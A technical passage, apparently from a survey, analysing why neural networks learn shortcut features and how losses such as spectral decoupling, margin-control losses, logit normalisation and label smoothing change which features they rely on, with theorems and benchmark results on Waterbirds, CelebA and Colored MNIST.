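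The theorem no longer holds when d exceeds n, because many sets of weights then give uniform margins, and some of them use the shortcut. With a strong shortcut and far more noise dimensions than examples, the shortcut contributes 0.8 to the margin of every ordinary example and −0.8 to the margin of every exception under the smallest-norm weights. The noise supplies the remaining 0.2 and 1.8. Training with the squared loss, starting from zero weights, would reach this solution. Modern networks have more parameters than training examples, so uniform margins alone do not guarantee that they use the right feature.

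Theorem 2 also requires a stable feature with no noise of its own. Otherwise, the squared loss can favour the features of larger clusters, as in Lim and colleagues' analysis.

### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues also asked why a model would use a shortcut when other features, which they call invariant features, predict the label perfectly. They assume that the shortcut takes only two values and is independent of the invariant features given the label. They found two causes, one in the max-margin solution and one in how long training takes to reach it.

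The first cause, "geometric skew", arises when exceptions are easier to fit than the whole dataset. Let w_all be the smallest weights on the invariant features that give every example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the smallest that do so for the exceptions alone. If ρ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and the shortcut takes the values ±1, the shortcut's weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/ρ − 1

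When ρ = 0.01, the shortcut has a weight of at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. The lower bound on the weight is uninformative once ρ reaches 1/4. When ρ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

To demonstrate geometric skew on real images, they passed handwritten digits through a layer of random features and trained a linear classifier to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The norm of the max-margin solution grew as they added training images, presumably because larger samples contain more difficult digits. Fitting only the few exceptions to the shortcut therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting the full dataset, so a classifier that uses the shortcut for the other images has a smaller norm overall. The mechanism is the same as in Puli and colleagues' task, with variation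 between real digits in place of artificial noise.

The bound from Nagarajan and colleagues can show that the shortcut has some weight, but that weight need not cause errors. In the table above, a shortcut contribution of 0.09 leaves test accuracy at 100%. Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues compares the shortcut with the stable feature, so it can show that accuracy on exceptions is at most 50%, but it applies to a much narrower kind of data.

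The second cause, "statistical skew", appears even when the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut. If a share p of the training examples agree with the shortcut, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that under the exponential loss, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to that of the invariant features is at most a constant times

ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t

after training time t. A similar lower bound shows that the ratio cannot shrink any faster than 1/ln t. The slowly shrinking background weight in the earlier bird-and-background example is one case of this.

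To separate this effect from geometric skew in networks, a 2020 experiment used two copies of every training image, one in which an added shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. The researchers then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, yet a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the shortcut after training on the unbalanced set than on the balanced one. Since the two sets differed only in how often each image appeared, this is good evidence that part of a network's dependence on a shortcut comes from the course of training.

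### What more training would do

If the max-margin solution uses the shortcut, gradient descent with cross-entropy will eventually move a linear model toward that solution's direction, whichever feature the model learned first. This happens even if the model starts with all its weight on the stable feature. More training brings the model closer to that direction, so only early stopping, different data or a different training objective can help.

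Starvation during training makes the opposite prediction. The stable feature is part of the eventual solution, but confident predictions leave too little gradient to learn it in a reasonable time. More training should then help, if only very slowly, and learning the stable feature first should help a lot. (With weight decay, starvation can also affect the end point, as in the two-feature theorem of *Gradient Starvation*.)

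The two explanations overlap, because saturation also makes cross-entropy approach the max-margin solution. Memorisation can fit into either one. In the norm argument, noise reduces the norm of the shortcut solution. Bayat and colleagues instead emphasise that once the model has memorised the exceptions, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so they no longer push the model towards the stable feature.

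Training for longer rarely settles whether a network is converging to a bad solution or converging very slowly to a good one. Puli and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 3,000 examples of their task with d = 100. After 40,000 passes over the data, its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰, but its test accuracy was still under 40%. Convergence to a bad solution would produce this result, and so would convergence to a good one at a rate of 1/ln t.

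In some networks, longer training can reverse an early preference for a shortcut, depending on the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* tracked a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature throughout training. The network learned the spurious feature early with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. With stochastic gradient descent, it later learned some of the core feature but kept the spurious one. With Adam, it soon dropped the spurious feature in favour of the core feature.

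## What does a penalty on the logits change?

Plain cross-entropy rewards larger margins without limit. A penalty on the logits stops this at a finite margin, beyond which an example pushes back. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed the best-known version, spectral decoupling, in *Gradient Starvation*. It drops weight decay and adds the squared logit to each example's loss, multiplied by λ/2. Because the label is +1 or −1, the squared logit equals the squared margin, so the loss is

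ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) m²

and the gradient weight is 1/(1 + e^m) − λm.

Intuitively, a network can lower the loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. More confidence in the old feature also raises the margins of all the other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty. Learning a new feature avoids this increase if the feature mostly affects examples whose margins are still small.

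### How the coupling cancels

Under weight decay, the gradient weights of different examples depend on one another through the kernel matrix K = U S² Uᵀ. To see what the logit penalty does to this matrix, write θⱼ for the component of the parameters along feature j. Summed over the examples, the penalty is

(λ/2) Σⱼ sⱼ² θⱼ²

Weight decay penalises all directions equally, but this penalty is heavier on strong features. At the optimum, θⱼ = (1/(λsⱼ)) Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ gᵢ, where gᵢ is the logistic part of the gradient weight, 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)). Under weight decay the factor in front of the sum is sⱼ/λ. Converting parameters back into margins multiplies by sⱼ once more, so with the logit penalty the strengths cancel, and the matrix that couples the examples becomes

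U S² S⁻² Uᵀ = U Uᵀ

If the model can produce any list of outputs on the training examples, U Uᵀ is the identity matrix. The dual equation is then

dgᵢ/dt = η [ log((1 − gᵢ)/gᵢ) − gᵢ/λ ]

No other example appears in it. Unlike the starvation theorem, this result does not require U to be close to an identity matrix.

In the earlier two-feature example, strengthening feature 1 under weight decay reduced the response to feature 2 from 0.90 to 0.62. With spectral decoupling and the same λ of 0.01, the response to feature 2 is 0.67 however strong feature 1 is, which is only slightly higher than 0.62. The penalty mainly limits the response to feature 1, the dominant feature, keeping it at 4.7 instead of letting it rise from 6.3 to 9.0.

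### The same direction as the squared loss

Since each example now has its own equation, every example ends at the same margin. Setting the gradient weight to zero gives

λm = 1/(1 + e^m)

The left side rises with m and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution, m*.

| λ | Final margin m* | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |

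The squared loss also brings every example to the same margin, namely 1. In the kernel regime, this makes the two classifiers equivalent. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training examples' vectors φᵢ to the parameters, so training that starts from zero never leaves the set of such combinations. Within this set, only one choice of parameters produces any given list of margins. If θ_sq is the squared-loss solution, then m*·θ_sq gives every example the margin m*, and therefore

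θ_SD = m* · θ_sq

The two classifiers predict the same label for every new input. The coefficient λ affects how confident the predictions are, but not which features they rely on.

Spectral decoupling therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as the squared loss, including the uneven split between two cues that always occur together and the zero weight on a rare feature.

This equivalence weakens one of Pezeshki and colleagues' reasons for preferring their penalty to the squared loss. They argue that a target for the squared loss is hard to choose because some cats have more "catty features" than others. But in the regime they analyse, their penalty also gives every cat the same target.

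The two losses differ in speed. Near the target, the gradient weight of the squared loss changes by 1 for each unit of margin. For spectral decoupling, it changes by about 0.24 when λ = 0.1 and by 0.042 when λ = 0.01. At the same learning rate, the last and weakest features therefore take about four times as long to learn with λ = 0.1 as with the squared loss, and about 24 times as long with λ = 0.01. A very weak penalty leads to the same end point, but for most of training the model behaves as it would under plain cross-entropy.

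### When the model cannot reach the target everywhere

The cancellation fails when there are more training examples than model parameters, because U Uᵀ is then not the identity. It therefore fails in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, which has 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates. Spectral decoupling still reached 100% test accuracy on this task within 5,000 passes over the data, because putting all the weight on the stable feature can bring every margin to the target.

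Real images rarely allow this. For data that no linear model can fit exactly, Lim and colleagues prove in their Corollary 3.3 that the solution approaches the direction of the squared-loss solution as λ goes to infinity. The network's output is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features fⱼ, and at the optimum each weight satisfies

λ wⱼ E[fⱼ²] = E[ y fⱼ / (1 + e^m) ]

where E is the average over the data. A very strong penalty pushes all the weights, and so all the margins, towards zero. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is then close to 1/2 for every example, and the equation becomes wⱼ = E[y fⱼ]/(2λ E[fⱼ²]). This is the squared-loss weight divided by 2λ. Adding the penalty to the squared loss itself has even less effect, since it divides every weight by 1 + λ and leaves the decision boundary where it was.

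They checked this with a two-layer network on four clusters, as they had for the squared loss. With λ = 0.1, the penalty moved the cross-entropy boundary. With λ = 1.0, it matched the squared-loss boundary. Both boundaries still tilted towards the shortcut clusters.

For moderate penalties, the closest result comes from Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. Their loss is (1 − α) times cross-entropy plus α times any convex, symmetric function of the logit, a family that also includes label smoothing. They assume that the inputs, multiplied by their labels, follow a single Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The margins of a linear model are then Gaussian too, so the loss depends only on their mean and standard deviation. For a given mean, a wider spread always raises a convex loss. Scaling the weights changes both numbers by the same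 factor, so the best direction is the one with the smallest ratio of standard deviation to mean. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method from 1936:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

The squared loss leads to the same direction, whether or not the data are Gaussian. Neither the strength nor the form of the penalty affects this direction. In simulations with heavier-tailed noise, where the theorem does not apply, Beck and colleagues found that the direction jumped as soon as α was above zero and then changed little, although the length of the weight vector kept changing.

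Fisher's formula also shows when a shortcut will survive. If the features are uncorrelated once multiplied by the label, feature j contributes μⱼ²/σⱼ² to the average margin, up to a common factor. Tripling a feature triples both its mean and its standard deviation, so its contribution stays the same, and a large background feature loses its early advantage by the end of training. But reliability still matters. A background that matches the label in 95% of images has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19, so it contributes 4.3. If the bird feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it contributes 4.0. When the background doesn't match the label, it subtracts 4.7, so the model misclassifies a typical image of this kind. No choice of λ would fix this under the squared loss, and cross-entropy with a strong penalty has the same limit.

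The Gaussian assumption does not hold for data like Waterbirds, where ordinary and exceptional images form separate groups with different margins. Beck and colleagues argue that the result should still hold approximately whenever the margins cluster tightly around the target, because any smooth loss is nearly quadratic close to its minimum. This argument is weakest for the exceptions that the model still gets wrong, which matter most here, because their margins are far from the target.

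They also show that the benefit depends on the amount of data. Suppose the signal has no noise of its own and all the other coordinates are noise. With any convex logit penalty, the trained model classifies new data perfectly if and only if there are fewer dimensions than examples. Without a penalty, when there are many dimensions, the model starts to overfit once there are half as many dimensions as examples. Between these two thresholds, a model with a weak penalty first overfits and recovers much later, and the delay grows without limit as α goes to zero. This agrees with the slow convergence calculated above.

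### Other losses with a target

Puli and colleagues regard spectral decoupling as one of four "margin control" losses, which all decrease up to a target margin and increase after it. They justify them by the theorem on uniform margins and not by decoupling. The other three are:

- σ-damp, which evaluates the logistic loss at m·(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of m, where σ is the sigmoid function and T is a constant. This damped margin is largest at m = 1.278T, which is therefore the target.
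- σ-stitch, which equals the logistic loss up to a target u and then mirrors it, so that a margin of u + 1 costs the same as u − 1.
- marg-log, which adds λ log(1 + m²) to the logistic loss.

The table shows how they change the gradient weight, with λ = 0.1, T = 1 and u = 1.

| Loss | Target | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
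| Spectral decoupling | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.49 | −1.00 |
| σ-stitch | 1 | 0.50 | jumps from 0.27 to −0.27 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| marg-log | 2.65 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.032 | −0.020 |
| σ-damp | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.031 | −0.013 | −0.00020 |

Spectral decoupling and σ-stitch pull overconfident examples back strongly, while the other two losses barely do. Under σ-damp, an example at a margin of 10 has almost no gradient, so the loss saturates again beyond the target. This matters only if training overshoots. If every example can reach the target and training gets them there, all four losses lead to the squared-loss direction in the kernel regime.

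Logit normalisation limits confidence in another way. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) splits the vector of a network's logits, f, into its length ‖f‖ and its direction. Scaling up the length never changes the predicted class, but it lowers cross-entropy on every example that the network already classifies correctly. The remedy is to compute cross-entropy from f/(τ‖f‖), where τ is a fixed constant. By the chain rule, the downhill direction with respect to f is

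(1/(τ‖f‖)) · (the part of (target − p) perpendicular to f)

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Longer logit vectors now bring no reward, and the gradient can only turn them. The method needs at least two outputs, since normalising a single logit leaves only its sign.

With two classes, the largest possible gap between the normalised logits is √2/τ. For τ = 1, the model can be at most 80% confident. For τ = 0.1, the largest gap is 14, so the example can still saturate almost completely. Normalisation therefore prevents saturation only if τ is not too small. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) applies a similar normalisation after training, which amounts to using a separate temperature for each input. This changes the confidence of a prediction but cannot change which features the network has learned.

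### Early experiments with spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues first trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then used its gradients to search for a small change to each test image that would make the network misclassify it. Accuracy on the altered images was 30.1% with plain cross-entropy and 67.7% with spectral decoupling, while accuracy on the original images stayed at about 93%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on altered images rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. They chose λ by the average of the accuracies on original and altered images. The improvement is large, but it shows only that one search method failed more often to find a change that fools the network. The test also measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which is different from neglect of a secondary feature.

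Their second experiment, on Colored MNIST, has a clear dominant feature, colour. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit correctly would score 75%. They combined two training sets, in which colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of the images respectively. In the test set it agrees for only 10%. All the networks in the table that were trained on colour images used the same kind of data, but invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features that work equally well across datasets, also requires a record of which training set each image came from.

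| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Pezeshki and colleagues tested which features the networks had learned using four kinds of image: digits with and without colour, and blank images with and without colour. On coloured blanks, where only the misleading colour was available, cross-entropy and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both networks had learned the colour. IRM scored 49.6%, which is chance. The cross-entropy network was more confident in its predictions: their entropy, which is zero when a network is completely certain, was 0.00, compared with 0.41 for spectral decoupling. When the digit was visible too, cross-entropy scored 23.9% and spectral decoupling 67.2%, so the shape of the digit could now outweigh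 the colour in the penalised network.

This is the most direct evidence that a logit penalty can strengthen a secondary feature, but the penalised loss alone does not explain the result. In the combined training data, colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%. When the two disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, so with unlimited data the best classifier under cross-entropy would follow the colour. A logit penalty makes that classifier less confident but never changes the sign of its output, so it would still score only 10% on the test set. The network that scored 68.4% was also less accurate on its training data than a classifier using colour alone would be. Something about the training run other than the minimum of the loss must have favoured the digit.

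The result in *Gradient Starvation* probably depends heavily on its settings. The paper used a coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which puts the target margin at about 8.7, and switched the penalty on at step 450. It chose both values by accuracy in the test environment, as is usual for this task. The paper's own web summary says that this "is indeed cheating" and that the results show only how much a model relies on spurious correlation. It also notes that ordinary overfitting begins at step 450, so it might be possible to find the right moment without the test set.

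### CelebA and different targets for each class

In CelebA's hair-colour task, the rarest group is blond men, with 1,387 of about 163,000 training images. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each loss. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to train on the worst group's loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%.

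For this task the penalty was changed to (λ/2)(f − γ)², where f is the logit, and λ and γ were tuned separately for each class. Dark hair used λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44, and blond hair used λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5. With these values, the loss including the penalty is lowest at a logit of about −1.6 for dark hair and +4.0 for blond hair. An image halfway between these two targets has a logit of 1.2, so the network classifies it as blond.

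The modified penalty thus limits confidence and also favours the rarer class when the network is unsure. The second effect would raise accuracy on blond men even if the network relied on gender as much as before, and it would lower average accuracy, which did fall. Comparing the penalty with ordinary cross-entropy at a lower threshold for "blond" would separate the two effects, but the published table does not include this comparison.

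### Benchmarks with and without group labels

Puli and colleagues (2023) tested all four margin-control losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text. They compared the losses with two other debiasing methods. "Just Train Twice" (JTT) trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. "Correct-n-Contrast" (CNC) uses a first model to guess the groups, then trains a second to produce similar representations for examples of the same class.

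None of these methods used group labels in training. In one set of experiments, the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. In the other, they used only accuracy averaged over the classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | CelebA, with labels | CivilComments, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, without | CivilComments, without |
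|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| marg-log | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| JTT | 71.7 | 75.2 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 | 81.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 67.8 | 61.4 |

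Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy in all six columns. The four formulas differ but produce similar gains, which suggests that having a finite target matters more than its exact form, as the theory predicts. Margin control has a clear advantage over JTT and CNC only without group labels. It is also faster, taking about 20 minutes per pass over CelebA, compared with 80 for JTT and 180 for CNC.

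The ranking among the four losses means little. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). At 80% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of three percentage points, which retraining does not reduce because the test images stay the same. The standard deviation between the two cross-entropy runs on CelebA was 9.4 points.

The Waterbirds result is also less strictly "without group labels" than it sounds, because half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds in the validation set appear on each background. A model that relies on the background does badly on this set, so selecting models by validation accuracy indirectly selects against the shortcut. CelebA is the better test because its validation set, with 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women, has the same imbalance as its training set. On CelebA, spectral decoupling gained 13 points and σ-stitch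 gained 19.

These experiments again used different settings for the two classes, because more than three quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class. The concern about favouring the rarer class therefore applies here too. The separate settings also meant that margin control had more hyperparameter combinations to search than cross-entropy. For the image tasks, Puli and colleagues considered eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay for cross-entropy. For spectral decoupling, they considered 96, by combining those eight with 12 pairs of class targets.

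The improvement depends heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, spectral decoupling scored 83% in one paper and 81% in the other when tuned with group information. The cross-entropy baseline scored 40% in the first and 73% in the second. The gain shrinks from 43 points to 9, almost entirely because the baseline is better.

Puli and colleagues examined this sensitivity by training on CelebA with eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Cross-entropy exceeded 60% accuracy on the worst group with only two of the combinations. Margin control exceeded 70% with all eight, although they retuned the other settings for each one. The best cross-entropy model came from the 13th of 20 passes over the data in a run with the higher learning rate. Its loss was still about 0.4 in every group, equivalent to a margin of 0.7. They conclude that a high learning rate and strong weight decay can also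 keep margins from growing, and so have a similar effect to a logit penalty. That fits their theory, but these settings also affect many other aspects of training.

Label errors limit how accurate any method can be on CelebA. When Puli and colleagues trained with σ-damp on a subset with groups of equal size, and therefore no shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 89%. Many of the remaining errors were on images of blond people labeled "not blond".

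### Tests without special tuning

In 2026, Lim and colleagues used the basic form of spectral decoupling, with λ = 0.1 and no class-specific targets. Accuracy was about the same as under cross-entropy and the squared loss. On Waterbirds, about 82% of the test predictions were correct, and slightly more matched the shortcut label. On CelebA, 95.1% were correct and 95.3% matched the shortcut label. Accuracy on their version of Colored MNIST stayed at about 92%.

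The shortcut label also remained easier to learn than the true label. Its availability (alignment with the strong directions of the kernel) was higher by 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.016 on CelebA, similar to the differences without the penalty.

These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because Lim and colleagues report overall agreement under the penalty, not worst-group accuracy. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's test images, so even a large improvement for them would barely change the overall figure. But the 642 waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the Waterbirds test set, so a ten-point gain in that group alone would raise overall accuracy by about one point. Rounding in Lim and colleagues' figures could hide a gain of that size but not a much larger one, so the basic penalty did not stop the network from relying on the background.

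Beck and colleagues tested the penalty by training only a linear classifier on frozen features from a ResNet-18. Accuracy rose as soon as they added the penalty and levelled off as they strengthened it. When they artificially enlarged the variation unrelated to the class, the classifier trained with plain cross-entropy became much less accurate, while the penalised classifier was less affected. This supports their theory of the last layer, but because the features were frozen, the experiment cannot show whether a penalty would change the features a network learns.

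The best evidence suggests that penalising confident logits does not make networks learn a wider range of features. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) found that a logit penalty and logit normalisation gave higher ImageNet accuracy (77.7% and 77.8%) than cross-entropy. But when new classifiers were trained on the frozen networks' features for other image tasks, the features from cross-entropy worked best. If the penalty had made networks learn a wider range of features, those features should have been more useful for the new tasks.

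The squared loss did much worse than the logit penalty in this test. On a task of identifying car models, for example, its frozen features gave 15.3% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for those from the logit penalty. The two losses give the same classifier in the kernel regime, where the features are fixed, but evidently not when the network learns its features. Retraining the whole network on each new task almost eliminated the difference, with average accuracies of 85.6% for the squared loss and 86.2% for the logit penalty.

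## Does label smoothing keep secondary features learning?

Label smoothing changes the labels, not the logits. Ordinary training pushes the predicted probability of the correct class towards a target of 1. Smoothing takes a small share α of that target and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. With two classes and the common choice α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05.

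The loss at margin m is then

ℓ(m) = (1 − α/2) log(1 + e^(−m)) + (α/2) log(1 + e^m)

Because log(1 + e^m) equals m + log(1 + e^(−m)), this is the logistic loss plus (α/2)·m. Smoothing therefore also penalises large margins, in proportion to the margin itself and not to its square. The gradient weight is

g(m) = 1/(1 + e^m) − α/2

which is zero at m = log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Below this target an example pushes its margin up, and above it the example pushes back. The table compares smoothing with a logit penalty that has a similar target.

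| Loss | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 2.94 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.043 | −0.050 |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.021 | −0.043 | −0.100 |

With K classes, the target is for the correct logit to exceed every other logit by log(K(1 − α)/α + 1). For 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the gap is 9.1. A gap of that size gives only 90% confidence, because the 999 wrong classes share the other 10%.

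If a model in the kernel regime can reach the target on every training example, label smoothing gives the same classifier as the squared loss, up to scale, for the same reason that a logit penalty does. But near the target, the gradient weight changes by only 0.0475 per unit of margin, compared with 1 for the squared loss, so the last features take about 21 times as long to learn.

A reversed gradient on confident examples does not directly help a secondary feature. Take the linear example with a bird feature of ±1 and a background feature of ±3, and suppose that the model uses only the background, with a weight of 5/3. Ordinary images then have a margin of 5 and exceptions have −5. Per exception there are 19 ordinary images, and the gradients on the two weights add up as follows:

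| | Bird weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +1.12 | −2.6 |
| Label smoothing | +0.12 | −5.3 |

Smoothing doubles the gradient that lowers the background weight but almost cancels the gradient that raises the bird weight. This is because the model is overconfident on 19 images, and training on them lowers the weight of every feature they contain, including the bird. The bird weight can grow quickly only after the background weight has shrunk. With enough training, the bird weight converges to 2.94 and the background weight to 0.

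### A preference for features that vary little

In this example, the model trained with smoothing ends up relying on the bird because the bird feature times the label has the same value on every image. In *For Better or for Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2025) generalize this to linear models with two classes. They split the input coordinates into a low-variance group L and a high-variance group H, and compare smoothing with cross-entropy plus weight decay.

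Their Theorem 3.3 covers weight decay. It assumes that H separates the classes better than L, meaning that for every unit-length direction in L, some unit-length direction in H gives a larger margin on every example. Under this assumption, at least half of the squared norm of the trained weights lies in H.

If the weights have length a in L, along u, and a smaller length b in H, then moving a small amount ε of weight from u to v raises every margin, which lowers the loss. It also reduces the squared norm by at least about 2ε(a − b), which lowers the penalty, so the original weights cannot have been optimal. The same argument applies to the max-margin solution.

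Theorem 3.6 covers label smoothing and does not depend on separability. It assumes that L carries some signal on average and that every direction in H varies by at least a fixed amount ρ after multiplication by the label. Under these assumptions, the weight that label smoothing puts on H goes to zero as the variation in L goes to zero.

This happens because label smoothing gives the margin a finite target. A model that uses only L can set its average margin to the target, and its remaining loss above the minimum is then at most proportional to the variance of L. A weight of length ε on H spreads the margins out, adding a variance of roughly ρε² or more. Since the smoothed loss curves upwards on both sides of the target, this spread raises the average loss, and the increase outweighs any benefit from using H unless ε is small.

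Chidambaram and Ge illustrate the theorems with a two-coordinate example. After multiplication by the label, the first coordinate lies anywhere between 1 and 10, and the second is always 0.1. The max-margin weights are 0.99 and 0.099, so the first coordinate contributes nearly all of each example's margin. The smoothed loss is lowest with a weight of 0 on the first coordinate and 29.4 on the second, which gives every example a margin of exactly 2.94. This solution's squared norm is nearly 900 times the max-margin solution's, but the smoothed loss does not penalize the norm.

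Logistic regression on 500 such points moved in the predicted direction but did not reach the predicted boundary. Chidambaram and Ge attribute the shortfall to the finite sample and the limited training time. The training time alone would explain it. They took 500 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, and near the solution, covering 63% of the remaining distance would take more than a million such steps.

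Proposition 3.9 extends part of the argument to any model and more than two classes. If g(X) is the vector of predicted probabilities, π(y) the share of class y and C a positive constant, then

smoothed loss ≥ its minimum + C · Σ_y π(y) · Var(g(X) | Y = y)

A model whose probabilities vary within a class therefore cannot reach the minimum. This result is much weaker than Theorem 3.6, because it constrains only the outputs, not the features behind them. It also does not distinguish smoothing from plain cross-entropy, since Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the distance between probability distributions, gives the same result for both losses with C = ½. However, the bound limits the logits differently under each loss. Under cross-entropy, the margins can vary widely while the probabilities barely change, since margins of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%. Near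 smoothing's target, the probabilities are more sensitive to the margin, and margins of 2 and 4 correspond to 88% and 98%.

### A marked pixel and a shaded background

Two of Chidambaram and Ge's experiments test whether this preference can make a network learn a shortcut. For the first, they kept two classes of CIFAR-10 and overwrote one number in each training image with +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. This mark identifies the class perfectly and never varies within it, but it is so small that using it requires a large weight. The test images had no marks. They trained logistic regression with 20 strengths of label smoothing, from 0 to 0.75, and 20 strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 0.1. They did the same with two classes of CIFAR-100.

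Test error was high at every level of label smoothing, but much lower at every non-zero level of weight decay. The paper concludes that the smoothed models had learned to use only the mark, based on the size of the weight on the marked number relative to the weights on all the others.

This is weaker evidence against smoothing than it seems, because plain cross-entropy without weight decay also failed. Chidambaram and Ge explain that they trained with Adam and probably stopped well before the max-margin limit. They report that adding weight decay to the smoothed models made no difference, but they added only 0.0005, about a tenth of the smallest non-zero amount in the other comparison.

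Adam alone could account for much of the failure. It moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step while the gradient keeps its sign. With their settings, about 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the weight on the marked number could reach about 10. A mark of 0.1 then adds 1 to the training margin. They found the same results with marks as small as 0.00001, where a weight of 10 adds only 0.0001, far too little to classify anything. But on a test image, the number in that position has its usual size of about 1, so the same weight shifts the logit by about 10 in an arbitrary direction.

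The second experiment is closer to a realistic shortcut. Chidambaram and Ge gave the background of each handwritten digit a very dark colour that depended on its class, and reassigned the colours among the classes in the test set. A two-layer network trained with smoothing again had high test error at every setting, while weight decay kept the error much lower. Weight decay succeeded only because the colours were dark, which made the digit the more separable feature. Chidambaram and Ge report that smoothing also fails with brighter colours. Weight decay favours large features, and the experiment was designed to make the digit the larger one, so the result does not show that weight decay protects against shortcuts in general.

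Both experiments also tested Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. It failed in the same way as label smoothing, as a parallel theorem for Mixup predicts.

### When even margins help

Puli and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that losses with a target margin remove shortcuts. Label smoothing with two classes is such a loss. In their linear task with more examples than coordinates, only the stable feature gives uniform margins, so label smoothing would end with a weight of 2.94 on that feature and none on the shortcut.

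The two results are compatible if the loss in both cases favors features that vary little within a class. Neither paper draws this connection, but it follows from their set-ups. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the stable feature is the label itself, so it never varies within a class, whereas the shortcut has the wrong sign in a tenth of the examples. In the marked images, the mark never varies within a class, but the photographed objects do. The design of each experiment therefore determined which feature the loss favored.

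On a new dataset, the effect of label smoothing therefore depends on how consistent each feature is, not on which one the network learns first. Suppose the stable feature in the linear task had some noise of its own. Multiplied by the label, a shortcut of size 10 has a mean of 8 and a variance of 36, so by Fisher's formula, which is only approximate for smoothing, it contributes 64/36, or about 1.8, to the average margin. A stable feature with a mean of 1 contributes more than that only if its standard deviation is below 0.75. Real birds differ in species, pose and size, so "bird" may not be a more consistent feature than "water". A shortcut with no exceptions is especially hard to remove with label smoothing, because its sign never varies within a class.

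The same preference can lead a model to use two features together. Chidambaram and Ge describe an earlier analysis of Mixup in which each example contains two features of its class, with strengths that vary but always add up to the same total, so a model that responds equally to both has a constant output. A simplified two-layer network trained with cross-entropy learned only one of the two features for almost every class, while one trained with a form of Mixup that always blends images half and half learned both. Label smoothing should also favour using both features, although the analysis did not cover it.

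### Tighter clusters and lost information

In a deep network, the features themselves change during training, so a loss can reduce variation by changing the representation instead of choosing among fixed inputs. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, explain how smoothing does this. Let x be the activations of the last hidden layer and w_k the output weights of class k, which they call its template. The squared distance between them is

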